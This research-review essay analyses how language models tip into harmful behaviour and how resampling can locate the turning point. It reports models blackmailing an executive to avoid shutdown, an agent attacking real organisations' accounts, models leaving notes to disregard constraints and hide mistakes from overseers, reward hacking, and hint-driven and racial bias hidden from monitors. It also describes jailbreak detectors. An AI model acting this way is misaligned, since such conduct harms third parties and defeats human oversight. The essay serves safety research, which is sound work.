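The persistence in this example comes partly from how the feature is defined. Li and colleagues end the window when the agent first decides to search for photos. Once the agent has searched, the finished run will contain that search even if the agent returns to coding a minute later. A more informative test would define the feature as "still looking at photos 20 actions later" and count how often it appears when the run is resumed just after the search.

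The model also takes the two modes and their frequencies as given. It would work equally well if Claude had checked the weather, so it can't explain why Claude chose a national park. It can't predict whether this happens in one run in a hundred or one in a million either. Because it assumes that both modes look alike until the split, it implies that nobody could tell from the text before the split which runs will switch.

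Real incidents may not follow this pattern. The conversation before Gemini's threat could have gradually made a hostile reply more likely, as the examples did in the persona experiments. Under the tipping-point formula, the prompt could have made the switch inevitable. Resuming the conversation many times from several earlier points would help distinguish these explanations. With a two-mode switch, the threat would be very rare in the resumed conversations until just before the point where it originally began, whereas accumulating evidence would make it steadily more common from one point to the next. Neither Google's statement nor Anthropic's account of the Yellowstone incident reports such a test.

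We also hear about these incidents only because they happened. Even very rare behaviour will appear in a widely used system, since behaviour that occurs once in ten million replies will occur about 100 times in a billion.

Unusual behaviour could also carry over from one run to another if a model leaves itself written instructions. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model in training that, on 27 occasions, left notes for its future work. The notes contained instructions to disregard its normal constraints and not to be subservient to humans. Another OpenAI model left notes about concealing mistakes from the person overseeing it. If a model reads such notes at the start of a run, misbehaviour may be much more likely from the outset, so an observer who studied only that run could miss where the change began.

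### How the first words settle a refusal

The two-mode model fits refusals better than the Yellowstone incident, because researchers can repeat the test and know which part of the reply to examine. A chatbot asked for dangerous information may refuse or comply. Refusals usually open with recognisable words, so the two kinds of reply diverge almost immediately.

Qi and colleagues (2024) pointed out how much safety training depends on these opening tokens. A model that begins by refusing will normally continue to refuse, but if its reply opens like a compliant answer, it may continue to comply, because its safe replies almost never begin that way. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found a large jump in the probability of a harmful reply within a few opening tokens.

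The result shows that the safety of a long reply can depend heavily on a very small part of it. It doesn't mean the first word causes the decision, because the request and the model's training determine how likely each opening is, and the network may already be more likely to refuse than to comply before it writes anything.

### Training a model to recover

One remedy is to train the model on replies that begin harmfully and then become safe. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the two modes overlap, because some safe replies now share their opening with harmful ones. The model can therefore still give a safe reply after a harmful opening.

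A simple calculation shows how much overlap is needed. Let $w$ be the share of replies that are harmful, and suppose they all begin with the same bad opening. If a fraction $r$ of safe replies also begin that way, the probability that the model recovers after the bad opening is

$$\frac{(1-w)\,r}{(1-w)\,r+w}.$$

The table gives the results when 1% of replies are harmful.

| Safe replies with the bad opening | Chance of recovery after it |
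|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |

A small overlap is enough here because harmful replies are rare. If 80% of replies were harmful, a 10% overlap would give a recovery rate of only about 2%.

Training on whole replies that begin badly and then correct themselves could also teach the model to begin badly more often. Developers can avoid this by supplying the bad opening as context and training the model only to write the correction.

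Li and colleagues say their theory explains why this kind of training worked for Qi and colleagues, but they support it with a mathematical argument, not a training experiment. More recent evidence from Anthropic is indirect. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that additional alignment training reduced *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

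These results suggest that training can reduce misbehaviour, but they don't isolate the effect of practising recoveries. Long agent runs are also a harder test than single replies. An agent may need to recover after hours of work, when its transcript contains many earlier steps and justifications that favour carrying on.

### Detecting the unusual mode

The two-mode model also suggests a way to detect misbehaviour. If $p_{\text{harmful}}(x)$ is the probability of a text in the harmful mode and $p(x)$ its probability under the whole model, Bayes' rule gives

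$$P(\text{harmful mode}\mid x)=w\,\frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(x)}{p(x)}.$$

If the probabilities were known exactly, this ratio would be an ideal detector of the mode. But a real model has no separate harmful mode to query, so Li and colleagues used an existing version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests. They compared the probability it gave a text with the probability the ordinary version gave it.

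They tested the method on seven kinds of attack designed to make the model answer harmful requests. In each test, they set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples. The table gives the *recall*, the share of attacks the detector caught.

| What the detector used | Recall, from worst to best attack type |
|---|---|
| Ratio for the prompt | 0–7.7% |
| Ratio for the reply | 0–10.0% |
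| Ordinary model's probability for the reply | 0.6–57.0% |
| Network activations | 66.3–100% |

The ratio for the reply detected 3% to 10% of cases for five kinds of attack, compared with the 1% expected by chance, and none for the other two kinds. Li and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may be a poor substitute for the harmful mode. But the ordinary model's probability alone did better than the ratio on six of the seven kinds, so comparing the modes added little in this test.

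Even a detector with high recall would produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the detector flagged 1% of harmless requests, about one in 11 of its alarms would be a real attack even if it caught every attack. With 10% recall, the share would fall to about one in 100.

### Which sentences lead to blackmail?

Resampling can show more directly which part of a transcript leads to misbehaviour. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies a fictional scenario in which an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that afternoon. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair.

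The researchers collected 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and generated 100 new continuations at each sentence. Another language model classified the outcomes, which ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Many of the original transcripts contained statements about self-preservation, such as a claim that the agent's survival mattered more than ethics. To test whether this motive caused the blackmail, Macar and colleagues tried to remove each such idea from the reasoning. If it came back later in different words, they resampled again from that point until it no longer appeared.

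Self-preservation was the easiest idea to remove, typically disappearing after one to four attempts. Removing it hardly changed the outcome: the Kullback–Leibler divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were equally likely, a divergence of 0.002 would shift each probability by only about three percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

The result for planning follows partly from the method. To measure an idea's effect, Macar and colleagues kept only continuations in which the idea never reappeared. A transcript that never again mentions a plan to blackmail someone is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the decision. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily blackmail someone without stating that motive.

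This finding still doesn't rule out self-preservation as a cause. The network might represent the motive without stating it, and the emails about the shutdown remained in the prompt throughout. Macar and colleagues therefore call the finding suggestive. It does show that a stated motive can have little effect on what a model does next.

The same study also tested whether inserted sentences could discourage the blackmail. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect, as did similar sentences copied from other transcripts. Sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects when the model itself produced them at that point, and some eliminated blackmail completely. A model may ignore or reverse an inserted sentence that doesn't fit the surrounding text, so an unsuccessful edit is weak evidence that the idea in the sentence doesn't matter.

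### Influence without a switch

Unexpected behaviour does not always come from one decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a smaller reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a transcript in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

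They then removed the hint from the prompt, cut the original reasoning off after each sentence, and let the model continue from each cut 100 times. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they kept more of the reasoning. The rise was gradual within individual transcripts, so it wasn't just an effect of averaging sudden jumps at different points.

Every selected transcript ended with the hinted answer, so the probability of that answer had to rise at some point. But the gradual rise suggests that the hint influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often with a hint. A monitor that looks for a single false statement could miss this kind of influence.

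Hiring decisions showed a similar pattern. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using résumés that were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Some recurring comments reliably changed the odds of an interview. For example, calling a candidate overqualified made rejection more likely.

On average, differences in which comments appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between candidates with stereotypically Black female and White male names. This result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Gender and ethnicity almost never appeared as reasons in the transcripts, so reading one transcript would rarely reveal the bias. The researchers saw the pattern only when they compared hundreds of transcripts.

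### Was the decisive step really decisive?

Anthropic's investigation shows how a single transcript can mislead. During a test, one of its internal research models broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped after identifying the systems as real. When Anthropic resumed the run from chosen points, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations. It may therefore have stopped the first time by luck, rather than because it tends to correct itself once it identifies the systems as real.

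The other models responded differently when Anthropic changed the evidence in their transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

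Earlier text probably influenced how Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of individual actions without the preceding transcript, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This is consistent with the model's belief persisting because the prompt and its own earlier reasoning supported it. But some interpretability evidence weakly suggested that the model was less confident internally than its statements implied, so its stated belief may not have been the reason for its actions.

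Researchers need a fair comparison to judge whether one action caused a failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method that replays an agent's run up to a chosen step, replaces one action, and lets the agent continue. It also replays the original action and generates new continuations from there. Suppose a run failed, and replacing one action leads to success 35% of the time. If the original action leads to success in 30% of new continuations, the replacement raises the success rate by only five percentage points, and the original failure was mostly due to bad luck after that step.

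The method needs an environment that researchers can restore exactly, and it checks that every replayed action produces the same result as before. Exact restoration is possible in a self-contained test but much harder on the open internet, where other people's systems keep changing.

It is also hard to say when misbehaviour begins. In *reward hacking*, a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded instead of doing the task properly. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes passages where a model considers a hack from those where it commits to one. A passage counts only as considering if the model asks whether to cheat or argues against it, and as committing if the model decides to cheat or works out the details.

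This distinction prevents a monitor from treating every mention of cheating as a decision to cheat. But these labels show when the model writes down its decision, which may be well after its preference has settled, as in the maze experiments. Resampling from points before and after the first labelled passage would show whether the model could still have decided against cheating when it wrote the decision down.
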